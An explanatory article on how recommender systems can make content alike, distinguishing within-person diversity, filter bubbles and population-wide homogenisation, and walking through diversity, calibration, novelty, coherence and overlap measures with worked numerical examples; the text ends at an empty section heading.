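# Homogeneous recommendations: how recommender systems make content alike, how diversity and cohesion are measured, and what they do for users and the public

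## What does a recommender system do, and when are its recommendations too alike?

A recommender system is software that picks and ranks items for a person, usually by predicting what that person will choose. The items can be films, songs, shoes, news stories or other people's posts. Online shops and media services rely on them because their catalogues are too large for anyone to browse. *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014) cites reports from 2008 that over 60% of Netflix rentals and 35% of Amazon's sales began with a recommendation.

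People who complain that recommendations are too alike may mean that they keep being shown one kind of film, or that the whole country is watching the same film. A change to the software can fix one of these problems and worsen the other, so it helps to know how the software chooses what to recommend.

### One request, from catalogue to screen

Examining a whole catalogue carefully each time somebody opens an app would take too long, so most recommender systems work in stages. Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, part of a course on machine learning, describes the common arrangement. First, a fast, rough model generates candidates. On YouTube, this step cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model then scores the candidates and selects around ten to display. Finally, a re-ranking step reorders the scored list for other aims, such as freshness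 or variety.

The social network X publishes code for its "For You" feed, which makes it possible to follow one request more closely, although Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* cautions that X released only part of it. In the account that X (2026) gives, a request begins with the user's record: recent likes, replies and reposts, and the list of accounts the user follows. One source supplies recent posts from those accounts. Another searches everybody else's posts for ones that resemble the user's history. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked account. For each post that survives, a neural network estimates the probability of fifteen different actions, among them liking the post, replying to it, lingering on it, muting its author and reporting it. The relevance score is a weighted sum of these:

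score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, and blocks and reports carry negative ones. The system sorts the posts by score and shows the user the top ones. "Relevance" here is therefore mostly a prediction of engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks, plays and watch time.

The network behind this feed scores each post without regard to the other candidates. X's engineers wanted this because it makes scores consistent and lets the system store and reuse them. But it also means that ten versions of one joke each receive the score they would have earned alone. A later step lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, which helps when all ten posts come from one account. If ten accounts make the same joke in their own words, none of the scoring steps that X describes would lower their scores.

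Recommender systems often add variety at this late stage, re-ranking. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetisation among the business objectives that companies typically handle there. But re-ranking can only rearrange what the earlier stages let through. If candidate generation returned only thrillers, the final list will contain only thrillers. Newer designs still work in stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) trains a single large network for the whole job but runs it as a cascade, narrowing the set of candidates from retrieval to light ranking to full ranking.

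The last step happens after the system shows its recommendations. *OneMall* (2026) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou records each item shown to a user, along with what the user did, as a training example. Items that are never shown produce no training examples. Recommendations influence what users choose, and those choices are used to train the system for its next recommendations. Researchers call this cycle a feedback loop, and a later section covers its consequences.

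### Collaborative filtering and embeddings

Much of the prediction uses collaborative filtering, an old method that draws on the behaviour of similar people. Google's *Collaborative filtering* explains it with a table that has a row for every user and a column for every film. A cell holds a 1 if the user showed interest in the film, either by rating it (explicit feedback) or by watching it (implicit feedback). Most cells are empty, and the task is to guess what belongs in them. If two people have liked many of the same films, a film that only one of them has seen is a reasonable suggestion for the other. The method needs no knowledge of what any film is about. Content-based filtering instead uses genre, author or mood to recommend more of what the user has already liked, without drawing on other users' behaviour. Hosanagar and colleagues point out that collaborative filtering can therefore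 recommend across genres, which content-based filtering does badly.

Modern systems make these guesses with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that places an item or a user as a point in a space. Google's example has two axes, one running from children's films (−1) to adult films (+1) and the other from arthouse to blockbuster. To predict interest, the system multiplies the user's and the film's coordinates on each axis and adds the results to get the dot product. With made-up coordinates, a viewer at (0.6, −0.8) likes adult arthouse films; *Memento* at (0.6, −0.7) scores 0.92 and *Shrek* at (−0.7, 0.8) scores −1.06. In practice, training sets the coordinates without anyone choosing the axes, moving the points until the dot products match the known cells of the table. Google's *Candidate generation overview* notes that videos watched by the same people end up close together. A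 film at nearly the same point as *Memento* gets nearly the same score, so the ten highest-scoring films tend to be similar. Popular items also tend to have longer vectors, meaning that their points are farther from the origin, which can raise their scores. This is one source of popularity bias, the tendency to recommend popular items more than people's tastes warrant.

### Three kinds of sameness

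A recommender system might show a viewer ten thrillers, each about a detective and a missing girl. Researchers say such a list has low within-person diversity, meaning that the items one person sees vary little, and anyone who looks at the screen can notice this.

In January, the same viewer watches thrillers, some comedies and a documentary about volcanoes. By June she watches only thrillers, because each month the system offered a little more of what she had chosen the month before. This narrowing of one person's exposure towards what that person already likes or believes is called a filter bubble. Detecting it requires her viewing history, not just a single screen of recommendations, and some idea of what she would have watched without them, since she might have lost interest in comedies anyway.

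Finally, suppose every viewer in the country gets the same ten films. Homogenisation is a fall in between-person difference, so that people see or consume more of the same things. It may not be a problem, and viewers could not detect it from their own recommendations alone, which might be very varied.

Recommendations can be diverse for each viewer but not across the population, or the reverse. Suppose a catalogue has 100 films, ten in each of ten genres, and each of ten viewers gets a list of ten films. If each viewer gets all the films of a different genre, every list is monotonous, but no two viewers share a film and every film is shown exactly once. Aggregate diversity, which is how evenly the whole population's exposure spreads over the catalogue, is then perfect. If all ten viewers instead get the same list, with one film from each genre, each list covers every genre, but the other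 ninety films are never shown and aggregate diversity falls.

A similar split appears in simulations. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), most of the recommenders made each simulated shopper's purchases more varied but the whole population's purchases less varied. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports long-term losses of diversity at both levels and recommends tracking change over time as well as the final state. So even the direction of an effect can depend on when it is measured. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) found the same ambiguity across 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*. They classify the filter bubble as an effect on individuals and concentration as an effect on the whole system, but they had to list "diversity" under individuals, items and the system.

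### Drifting apart and converging

The American activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" and popularised it in a 2011 book. In The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he defined it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalised filters build for each user. The idea came from a Google blog post announcing that search was now personalised for everyone. Pariser had assumed that Google showed everyone the same results, but when he and a friend tried the same search, their results were almost entirely different. WNYC Studios' radio interview *The Filter Bubble* gives a better-known example, in which two people searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill, and one got news of the spill while the other got stock tips. These anecdotes cover only a handful of searches, but they illustrate the fear that what people click on differs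 from what they need to know.

Pariser claimed that each person's view narrows and that people lose touch with each other as a result. Hosanagar and colleagues quote Pariser's description of the bubble as "a centrifugal force pulling us apart", and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had warned of much the same thing. But people's views can narrow without driving them apart. If every viewer's choices shrink towards the same few blockbusters, each viewer sees less variety but has more in common with other viewers.

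Critics who fear homogenisation expect that convergence. They reason that collaborative filtering passes information between people who would otherwise never have met, and so may lead them all to the same items. Hosanagar and colleagues found that users of a music service had more purchases in common after receiving recommendations, and took this as a sign that worries about fragmentation might be misplaced, at least in that setting. The same finding would hardly reassure someone worried about homogenisation. Both fears can come true together if people grow more alike within each group while the groups move apart.

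### When people want sameness

Similarity among recommendations can be useful, and the word "cohesion" covers two of its benefits. One is coherence, the degree to which the items in a single list belong together. A person shopping for a washing machine wants to see a list of washing machines, and a playlist for a dinner party should not jump from Chopin to thrash metal.

It is harder to say how much coherence people want. In *How Similar Is Too Similar?*, Lee (2011) played short clips from five-song playlists to eight listeners and compared their ratings with scores that other judges had given for the songs' similarity to a starting song. Across 21 playlists, the ratings tended to rise with the similarity scores (a correlation of 0.66). Yet all eight listeners wanted some variety, and six complained that certain lists were too similar. They also disagreed about what makes songs belong together.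 One listened for lyrics, another for tempo, and others for mood. The study can't establish what listeners in general prefer, because it had only eight participants, whom the researcher found through colleagues. But their disagreement suggests that a single feature may not be enough to measure coherence. A review of the field, *Current Challenges and Visions in Music Recommender Systems Research* (2017), raises the same doubt about scoring playlists by how similar their tracks are.

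The other sense of cohesion is common ground, the degree to which different people see the same items or kinds of item. Common ground gives people something to talk about. Hosanagar and colleagues quote Pattie Maes, who built one of the first recommender systems, on wanting to see a film partly because everyone else is talking about it. A list can be strong in one sense of cohesion and weak in the other. For example, a playlist of only Norwegian fiddle tunes is coherent but has little in common with what most other people hear.

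### What it means for users to be better off

Whether a monotonous list harms a user depends on what counts as harm. User welfare is how well off a person is as a result of the recommendations. Platforms cannot observe it, so they record engagement and hope that it rises and falls with welfare.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next item. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to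 open the app.

Suppose the reflective self enjoys an average of ten items per session, each worth two units, and the time spent on each item would be worth one unit elsewhere. Those ten items leave the user ten units ahead. After that, the user gains nothing more but keeps scrolling for as long as the impulsive self is drawn to the next item, losing one unit per item.

| Chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self | Average wasted items | Average session length | User's net gain |
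|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 11 items | +9 |
| 90% | 9 | 19 items | +1 |
| 95% | 19 | 29 items | −9 |

A platform that tracked session length would see steady improvement down the table until the last row, where a user who foresees the outcome never opens the app and engagement drops from its peak to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They also recognise that some content is more like salad than chips, and that longer sessions with it do mean happier users. The platform in their model is well-meaning, but it goes wrong by treating behaviour as preference.

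Retention, or whether people come back, is a closer measure of what they would endorse on reflection, but it takes time to observe, and people may stay on a service they dislike because their friends are there. Researchers can also ask people directly. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) describes a Twitter study in which political tweets selected by users' stated preferences left them more satisfied, and with fewer negative emotions, than tweets selected by engagement-based ranking. But a tired person and a rested one may rate the same evening differently. What people would endorse on reflection is probably closest to what most of us mean by being well off, but it is also the hardest to measure. Economists sometimes estimate consumer surplus instead, which is the value people get from a purchase beyond its price. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026)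 cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings produced substantially more surplus than a best-seller order, though the gains were unevenly spread.

Even a perfect measure of how much each person benefits from their own list would leave out the effects on other people. When one person watches a film, colleagues who have seen it gain somebody to talk to, but a system that fits each list to its recipient does not count that benefit. This matters more for news, because citizens who share few facts may find it hard to argue about policy, even if each of them likes the news they are shown.

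Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, borrow their goals from public service broadcasters such as the BBC, which aim to address everyone and to carry a wide range of culture. They argue that a recommender should introduce a whole population to work it would otherwise neglect, such as music or films from outside the West, and should do so as a shared experience. This may mean showing people things they would not have picked. Ferraro and colleagues want human editors who answer to a wider community to choose these works.

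## How is the variety within one person's recommendations measured?

Before choosing a formula for within-person diversity, a researcher has to decide which items to count. A news app might show a reader stories on ten subjects while she opens only the ones about football, so counting the stories shown would give a higher diversity than counting the stories opened. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommenders, compared readers' preferences, the stories the system showed them and the stories they clicked on. The differences in diversity it found depended on which of these it measured.

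### Average distance

The most common measure is intra-list diversity, the average distance between two items on a list:

ILD = (sum of the distances between all pairs of items) ÷ (number of pairs)

One way to measure variety is to average the distance between every pair of items in a list. A list of ten items has 45 pairs. The distance might depend on how many genres two films share, or on how far apart their embeddings are. Many papers instead report intra-list similarity, which averages similarities, so a lower number means more variety.

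The formula works with any kind of distance, which makes it popular but also hard to interpret. Jesse, Bauer and Jannach (2022), in *Intra-List Similarity and Human Diversity Perceptions of Recommendations*, list versions that use Amazon's book categories, food ingredients, film genres and the tags that listeners give to artists. They complain that researchers seldom justify their choice and may simply use whatever data they have. Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska (2024), in *User Perceptions of Diversity in Recommender Systems*, generated top-ten lists for 1,000 random users and scored every list in several ways. The correlation between intra-list diversity computed from tags and intra-list diversity computed from users' ratings was 0.0 for films and 0.6 for books. A claim that a system raised intra-list diversity by 10% therefore means little unless it states which distance was used.

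The average distance between pairs of items can also rise when a list becomes more repetitive. Ten films spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1 have an average distance of 0.41. Five copies of a film at 0 and five copies of a film at 1 have an average distance of 0.56, although the viewer has only two films to choose from. Vargas and others, cited by Dokoupil and colleagues, criticised pairwise measures for ignoring redundancy and the length of the list. They proposed binomial diversity, which multiplies a score for how well the list covers the genres by a score for how little it repeats them.

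### Entropy and the Gini coefficient

Other measures sort the items into categories and look at how evenly they are spread. Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p ln(p)

where p is the share of the list in each category. A list with only one genre has an entropy of 0. An even split between two genres gives 0.69, and an even split among five gives 1.61. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) describes a common use of this measure, in which researchers follow the entropy of a person's recommendations over time and treat a fall as a sign of a filter bubble. Some use category coverage instead, which is the fraction of all categories that appear on the list at least once.

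Researchers often rescale entropy to run from 0 to 1, and how they do so can change what it measures. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of categories that actually occur. The result measures how evenly a person's reading is spread across subjects but not how many subjects it covers, so a person who reads equally about two subjects scores 1, as does a person who reads equally about ten.

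The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, can also describe how unevenly one person's plays or purchases fall across categories. Sort the counts from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ. Then

G = Σ (2k − n − 1) xₖ ÷ (n Σ xₖ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every category has the same count and approaches 1 when one category out of many has all the items, so a high value means low variety. If a listener plays seven rock songs and one song each from jazz, folk and soul, the coefficient across those four genres is 0.45. Including six more genres from the catalogue that the listener never plays raises it to 0.78. A change in how the service labels its music could therefore make a listener look narrower. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), a software toolkit for testing recommenders, lists intra-list distance and the Gini coefficient among the most prominent diversity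 measures. Researchers more often apply the Gini coefficient to a whole population, which the next section covers.

### The Beatles, funk and Gregorian chant

Entropy and the Gini coefficient do not account for how similar the items are. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a listener who divides her time equally between two Beatles songs and another who divides his equally between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. Both have an entropy of 0.69 and a Gini coefficient of 0 because each plays two songs equally, although the second listener's songs have much less in common.

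Counting genres rather than songs would separate these two listeners, since both Beatles songs could count as rock. But it would give funk and soul the same score as funk and chant. Categories can also be too broad. *Evaluating Recommender Systems Qualitatively* (Faria, 2022) gives the example of a Harry Potter book and a *Lord of the Rings* book. Both are fantasy, and someone who doesn't know them may think they are alike, but someone who has read them could reasonably call the pair diverse.

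Embeddings avoid these sharp boundaries by measuring how similar each pair of songs is. Spotify trained its embedding on more than 850 million playlists, using a method originally developed for words in sentences. The model learned to predict a song from the songs around it in a playlist, which placed songs that often appear together near each other in a 40-dimensional space.

Anderson and colleagues then computed what they call a generalist-specialist score. They averaged the vectors of all the songs a person had played, weighted by the number of plays, to find the centre of that person's taste. The score is the average cosine similarity between the songs and this centre:

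GS = Σ (plays of song × cos(song, centre)) ÷ (total plays)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A specialist, whose songs cluster together, has a high score, and a generalist has a low one. If the two Beatles songs are 10 degrees apart, each is 5 degrees from the centre, and the score is 0.996. If funk and chant are at right angles, each is 45 degrees from the centre, and the score is 0.71.

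This score is closely related to intra-list diversity. If all the vectors have the same length and the person plays each song once, the square of the score equals the average cosine similarity over all pairs, including each song paired with itself. It therefore shares some of the weaknesses of an average. A listener who plays only funk and chant scores 0.71, and so does one whose songs lie in every direction around the centre, each at 45 degrees from it. Two songs that sound nothing alike will also end up close together if enough people put both in their wedding playlists.

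Among Spotify's users, the score had a correlation of −0.77 with entropy over genres. A negative correlation is expected, since a high score means less variety. Anderson and colleagues conclude that entropy would probably have given results similar to theirs, which a later section describes. The measures can still give different results for particular people and lists.

### Two lists and three measures

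Suppose an embedding has only one dimension, which runs from 0 for the lightest films to 10 for the grimmest. One list has two thrillers, at 7 and 8, and two crime dramas, at 8 and 9. The other has three comedies, at 1, 2 and 3, and a war film at 10.

| Measure | Thrillers and crime dramas | Comedies and a war film | More varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of genres | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Entropy over genres | 0.69 | 0.56 | Thrillers and crime dramas |
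| Intra-list diversity | 1.0 | 4.7 | Comedies and a war film |

Entropy is higher for the list of thrillers and crime dramas because it divides evenly between two genres, even though all four films are grim. Intra-list diversity is higher for the other list almost entirely because of the war film, as the three comedies alone have an average distance of only 1.3. Someone who wants a choice of moods would probably prefer the list with the war film, unless they dislike war films, since the other three films are all comedies.

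### Calibration

The right mixture of genres depends on a person's tastes, so a list is calibrated if its mixture matches the person's history. If somebody has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, a calibrated list would have about 70% romances and 30% action films. Steck (2018) proposed calibration in *Calibrated Recommendations* after showing that a person's main interests can crowd lesser ones out of a list.

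The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) explain in a survey that is also titled *Calibrated Recommendations*:

KL = Σ p(g) ln(p(g) ÷ q(g))

Here p(g) is the share of genre g in the person's history and q(g) is its share in the list. A film with four genres counts as a quarter of a film toward each. The divergence is 0 when the shares match and grows as they differ more. If the list leaves out a genre that is in the history, the formula divides by zero, so Steck blends a little of the history into the list's shares, commonly 1%. For the viewer with 70 romances and 30 action films, three lists of ten films would score as follows.

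| List | Divergence from history | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romances | 1.13 | 0 |
| 7 romances, 3 action films | 0 | 0.61 |
| 5 romances, 5 action films | 0.08 | 0.69 |

The calibrated list is more varied than ten romances but less varied than an even split, so whether calibration adds variety depends on what the system would have recommended otherwise. If a viewer has watched only romances, a perfectly calibrated list contains only romances, and Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that calibration can reduce diversity for such people. They also point out that old preferences may no longer matter. If the feedback loop has already narrowed what someone watches, a list that matches their history will be well calibrated and just as narrow.

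### Novelty, unexpectedness and serendipity

A viewer may already know all ten films on a list, even if the films are very different from one another. Researchers use three further terms for recommendations that introduce people to something new.

Novelty usually means rarity. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) starts from the fraction of users who have encountered an item. A common formula takes −log₂ of that fraction, so an item that half of all users have encountered scores 1 and an item that one in 1,024 has encountered scores 10. An item's score is the same for every user, so an obscure fiddle tune counts as novel even for someone who plays it daily.

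The preface to *Proceedings of the Workshop on Novelty and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (Castells, Wang and colleagues, 2011) describes unexpectedness as a kind of novelty that depends on the user. One way to estimate it is pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two items appear in the same people's histories with how often they would by chance. An item is unexpected if it seldom appears alongside anything the person has chosen.

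Serendipity generally requires that the person also likes the surprise, but a system could score well on rarity by recommending obscure films at random, even if the viewer ignores them. *SPADE* (Vente, Peirsman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure designed to prevent this. For each user, the researchers plot every item by its popularity and by its similarity to the user's history. The most predictable recommendations lie along the outer edge of the plot, where no other item is both more popular and more similar. The measure is the average distance from this edge. It counts only recommended items that match choices of the user's that were held back for testing, so random items the user never chose add nothing to the score.

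Surprise is difficult to infer from click records, though. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026) develops a questionnaire to measure serendipity as people experience it, and argues that researchers rarely check their formulas against that experience. It cites a study by Chen and colleagues that compared several formulas with users' agreement that an item was "a pleasant surprise". The correlations were small and mostly not statistically significant. *The Serendiptionnaire* suggests using each formula to measure only one part of the experience, since a recommendation can be unusual without being intriguing.

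### Coherence

A playlist can contain a wide range of music and still sound coherent. Coherence is hard to measure, partly because researchers don't agree on how to define it. In *The impact of playlist characteristics on coherence in user-curated music playlists*, Schweiger, Parada-Cabaleiro and Schedl (2025) describe it as "vaguely defined as smooth transitions between tracks" and propose a formal measure because the field has no standard one.

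One approach ignores the order of the songs and asks how much a feature such as tempo or energy varies across the playlist. Low variance means that the songs are consistent. Another approach compares each song only with the next. The two can give quite different answers. Consider six songs with these tempos, in beats per minute:

- 80, 90, 100, 110, 120, 130
- 80, 130, 90, 120, 100, 110

Both playlists contain the same tempos, so they have the same variance and intra-list diversity. But the average change from one song to the next is 10 beats per minute in the rising playlist and 30 in the other. The rising playlist covers the whole range without a sudden jump, so it is both varied and coherent.

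It isn't clear how much listeners care about this. In *Does Track Sequence in User-Generated Playlists Matter?*, Schweiger, Parada-Cabaleiro and Schedl describe the results of earlier user studies as largely inconsistent and instead study 704,166 playlists that people made themselves. These playlists show which songs people put together, but the order may not be deliberate, because many people listen on shuffle or add songs as they discover them. Tempo is also only one feature, so a playlist with smooth changes in tempo could still jump between very different lyrical themes, and the listeners in Lee's study disagreed about which features matter.

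The order of films in a list seems to have little effect on how varied the list looks. In a study by Jesse and colleagues, people rated diversity on a five-point scale, giving an average of 4.14 to a list that grouped similar films and 3.94 to a list that separated the same films. The researchers had expected grouping to make the list seem less diverse.

### Do people see the variety that the formulas report?

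People often agree about whether two films are similar. Jesse and colleagues describe a study by Colucci and others in which all participants gave the same answer for 62% of the film pairs they judged. Even the best of three algorithms did less well, as only 55% of the pairs it classified as similar were pairs that people also considered similar.

In their own research, Jesse and colleagues tested whole lists in four studies of films and recipes. The studies had 531 participants in total, and each rated three lists of seven items. In the largest film study, similarity computed from embeddings had a correlation of −0.39 with how diverse people found the lists. This relationship is moderate, and extreme cases account for much of it. A list of Batman films got 2.37 out of 5 for diversity, while the least similar list of recommendations got 4.05. But people did not notice the difference between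 the lists with low and medium similarity. Users may therefore not notice an improvement that looks large in a table of results.

Dokoupil and colleagues found a similar limit with 216 participants, who compared lists of recommendations based on films or books they had said they liked. The researchers had added different amounts of variety to the lists. Participants ordered pairs of lists correctly 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 70% of the time when one list had very little added variety and the other had a great deal.

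The choice of distance also affected how diverse a list seemed to people. When participants chose the most diverse of three lists, 101 picked the one diversified by genre, 72 the one diversified by plot summary and 43 the one diversified by users' ratings. People seem to notice genres more readily than patterns in other users' ratings, since they can't see those ratings.

People also tended to choose the less relevant list as the more diverse one. Lower relevance predicted their choices in 61% of comparisons, about the same as the best diversity formula. Dokoupil and colleagues suggest that people may partly confuse variety with poor recommendations when differences in variety are small. When asked what diverse recommendations were, 59% of participants chose a selection of very different items, but 33% chose items very different from those they had consumed before. The second definition is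 closer to unexpectedness, and intra-list diversity does not measure it.

How well a diversity measure matches people's perceptions may also depend on their backgrounds. *Perceptions of Diversity in Electronic Music* (2021) found that computed measures could identify the more diverse of two lists to some extent, especially when listeners strongly agreed. According to Jesse and colleagues, the measures in that research matched the perceptions of listeners aged 18 to 35 from Western, educated societies particularly well.

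A more recent experiment separated the variety of a list from the variety of what people chose from it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations*, gave each of 100 people twelve films, six from genres they liked and six from genres they had not selected. Half discussed the films with one chatbot, and half with three chatbots that had different personas. With three chatbots, the films people picked had higher entropy (0.92 against 0.76), and people rated the recommendations as more novel but not significantly more diverse.

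This is weaker evidence of a gap between formulas and perception than it first appears. Both groups received lists with the same mixture of familiar and unfamiliar genres, so people who judged the lists rather than their own picks had no reason to rate them differently. The entropy result is also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues describe it as measuring the group's combined choices, but two equally common genres would produce roughly 0.76, which seems very low for fifty people with different tastes. When they analysed each person's choices separately, they found no significant difference between the groups in entropy or intra-list diversity.

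Zhou and colleagues suggest that people may need visible cues, such as films grouped by category, before they notice variety. Anderson and colleagues cite research by Hu and Pu in which the way results were presented influenced how much variety people saw in them. Putting the same twelve films under genre headings would not change their entropy or intra-list diversity, but it might make the list look more varied.

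## How are sameness and common ground across many people measured?

To tell whether people are becoming more alike, researchers can either measure how a whole population's consumption is spread across the catalogue or compare people with each other.

Suppose a music service has four songs, A, B, C and D, and four listeners. In January, each listener plays a different song twice. In June, every listener plays A once and B once. The service records eight plays in both months. Each listener hears two songs in June instead of one, but the number of different songs played across all listeners falls from four to two.

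| Measure | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue coverage | 4 songs | 2 songs |
| Gini coefficient across the catalogue | 0 | 0.5 |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average overlap between listeners | 0 | 1 |
| Each listener's entropy | 0 | 0.69 |

### Coverage and concentration

Catalogue coverage is the share of items that reach at least one person. Slokom (2024), in *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?*, computes it from recommendations, but it can be computed equally well from plays or purchases. It resembles a count of species in a forest, and *Recommender Systems* (2023) traces measures of this kind to ecology.

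Coverage counts a song with one play the same as a song with a million. For this reason, *A probabilistic model to resolve diversity-accuracy challenge of recommendation systems* (2015) instead uses Shannon entropy across all users' lists, which accounts for how often each item appears.

The Gini coefficient also reflects this when researchers apply it to the total plays of every item in the catalogue. In January, the four songs have two plays each and the coefficient is 0. In June, the totals are 4, 4, 0 and 0, and the coefficient is 0.5. Including the zeros matters, as it does for genres that a listener never plays, because without them the coefficient would be 0 in both months. If the catalogue held another 96 songs that nobody ever played, the coefficient would rise only from 0.96 to 0.98, even though half the songs in use had been lost.

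*The Diversity Paradox revisited* includes unconsumed items in its Gini coefficient for the population but leaves them out of its coefficient for each individual. Our four listeners each have an individual coefficient of 0 in both months because each plays their songs equally often. A fall in the individual coefficient therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people are trying new things. In the paper's simulation of music listening, one recommender lowered this coefficient mainly by spreading people's plays more evenly over artists they already listened to.

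The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, adds up the squares of the items' shares:

HHI = Σ (share of item)²

The index is the sum of the squares of each song's share of plays. If four songs have equal shares, it is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and if two songs have equal shares, it is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. The index is also the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same song. Its reciprocal can be read as an effective number of songs, which falls from four to two in this example. Adding songs that nobody plays changes neither value.

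Because the index squares each song's share of plays, it depends mostly on the hits. If one song has half of all plays and a hundred others share the rest equally, the index is 0.2525. If fifty of those hundred songs are no longer played and their plays go to the other fifty, the index rises only to 0.255, although coverage has nearly halved. The index may be enough for studying the dominance of a few stars, but coverage or the Gini coefficient is better for studying how obscure musicians fare.

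### Overlap between people

A thousand plays might come from a thousand listeners or from one devoted fan, and none of these measures can tell the two apart. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* therefore counts each item's distinct users as well as its total use. To see directly whether people consume the same things, it compares them two at a time with the Jaccard index:

J = (items both people consumed) ÷ (items either person consumed)

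The index is 0 when two people have consumed none of the same items and 1 when they have consumed all the same items. Averaging it over all pairs gives a figure for the population. Our four listeners make six pairs, and the index for each pair rises from 0 to 1.

Some researchers divide the number of shared items by the length of the list instead. *A probabilistic model to resolve diversity-accuracy challenge of recommendation systems* defines the distance between two users' lists as 1 minus the fraction of items they share. Two lists of ten items with five in common have a distance of 0.5 by this formula, but their Jaccard index is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33, for a distance of 0.67.

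The size of the catalogue also affects overlap, because people choose the same items less often when they have more to choose from. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated Amazon shoppers overlapped much more than simulated Last.fm listeners, but the Amazon data had 1,448 items and the Last.fm data had 9,254 artists. A change in overlap on one service is therefore easier to interpret than a difference between two services.

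An average over pairs can also hide how a population is divided. Suppose two of our listeners play only A and B, while the other two play only C and D. Two pairs overlap completely and four don't overlap at all, so the average is 0.33. Now suppose all four listeners play the same hit, and each also plays one song that nobody else plays. Every pair shares one of the three songs they play between them, so the average is again 0.33. But the first population is split into two groups with no songs in common, while everyone in the second could talk about the hit.

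### How the levels fit together

Entropy can connect the variety in each person's consumption to the variety in the population's. To pool consumption, average everybody's shares, giving each person equal weight. Then

pooled entropy = average individual entropy + Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much people differ. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (the measure used for calibration) from each person's shares, p, to the pooled shares, m:

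JS = average over people of Σ p ln(p ÷ m)

The logarithm splits into ln(p) − ln(m). The part with ln(p) averages to minus the average individual entropy, and the part with ln(m) becomes the entropy of the pool because p averages to m. Moving the average individual entropy to the other side gives the identity.

For our listeners, it gives ln 4 = 0 + ln 4 in January and ln 2 = ln 2 + 0 in June. The table adds two other ways they might have changed.

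| What the four listeners play | Pooled entropy | Average individual entropy | Difference between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different song each (January) | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| All play A and B (June) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two play A and B, two play C and D | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| All play A, B, C and D | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

Between January and June, each person's variety rises by 0.69, but the difference between people falls by 1.39, so the population's variety falls by 0.69. A recommender can therefore broaden everyone's taste while narrowing what the population consumes. This happens whenever the difference between people falls by more than each person's variety rises.

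The last two rows show that individual taste can broaden without reducing aggregate diversity. They also show that if pooled entropy stays the same, any increase in individual variety must come with an equal decrease in the difference between people. A platform that already spreads consumption evenly over its catalogue cannot make each person's consumption more varied without making people more alike.

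The figures depend on how much each listener counts and on what counts as an item. If one January listener played A 97 times while the others played their songs once each, pooling the raw plays would give an entropy of 0.17 instead of 1.39. The identity still holds if the individual terms are weighted by plays too, but it then describes the service's traffic more than its audience. If A and B are rock while C and D are jazz, counting by genre gives each listener an entropy of 0 in both months, so nobody's taste has broadened, but pooled entropy still falls from 0.69 to 0.

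Variance splits in a similar way. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) gives each item a position on a numerical scale of genre. Its "intra-user diversity" is the variance within each person's consumption, averaged across people, and its "inter-user diversity" is the variance of people's average positions. When everyone consumes the same number of items, the two add up to the variance of everything consumed.

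They combine these quantities into two further measures:

filter bubble effect = inter-user diversity ÷ intra-user diversity

homogeneity = 1 ÷ √(inter-user diversity² + intra-user diversity²)

Their "filter bubble effect" therefore measures how far apart people are relative to the breadth of their tastes, not just how one person's exposure narrows over time. Their "homogeneity" can also differ from what most people mean by the word. If song A is at 1 on the scale, C at 2, D at 3 and B at 4, then from January to June inter-user diversity falls from 1.25 to 0 and intra-user diversity rises from 0 to 2.25. Homogeneity falls from 0.80 to 0.44, even though all four listeners end up with identical songs.

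The way measures are defined can create a trade-off between them. According to Anwar and colleagues, two earlier studies measured the filter bubble roughly as 1 ÷ intra-user diversity and homogeneity roughly as intra-user diversity ÷ inter-user diversity. If people's tastes broaden while their averages stay the same, the first measure must fall and the second must rise. A finding that recommenders reduce filter bubbles but increase homogenisation may therefore result partly from these definitions.

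### Familiarity with chosen kinds of culture

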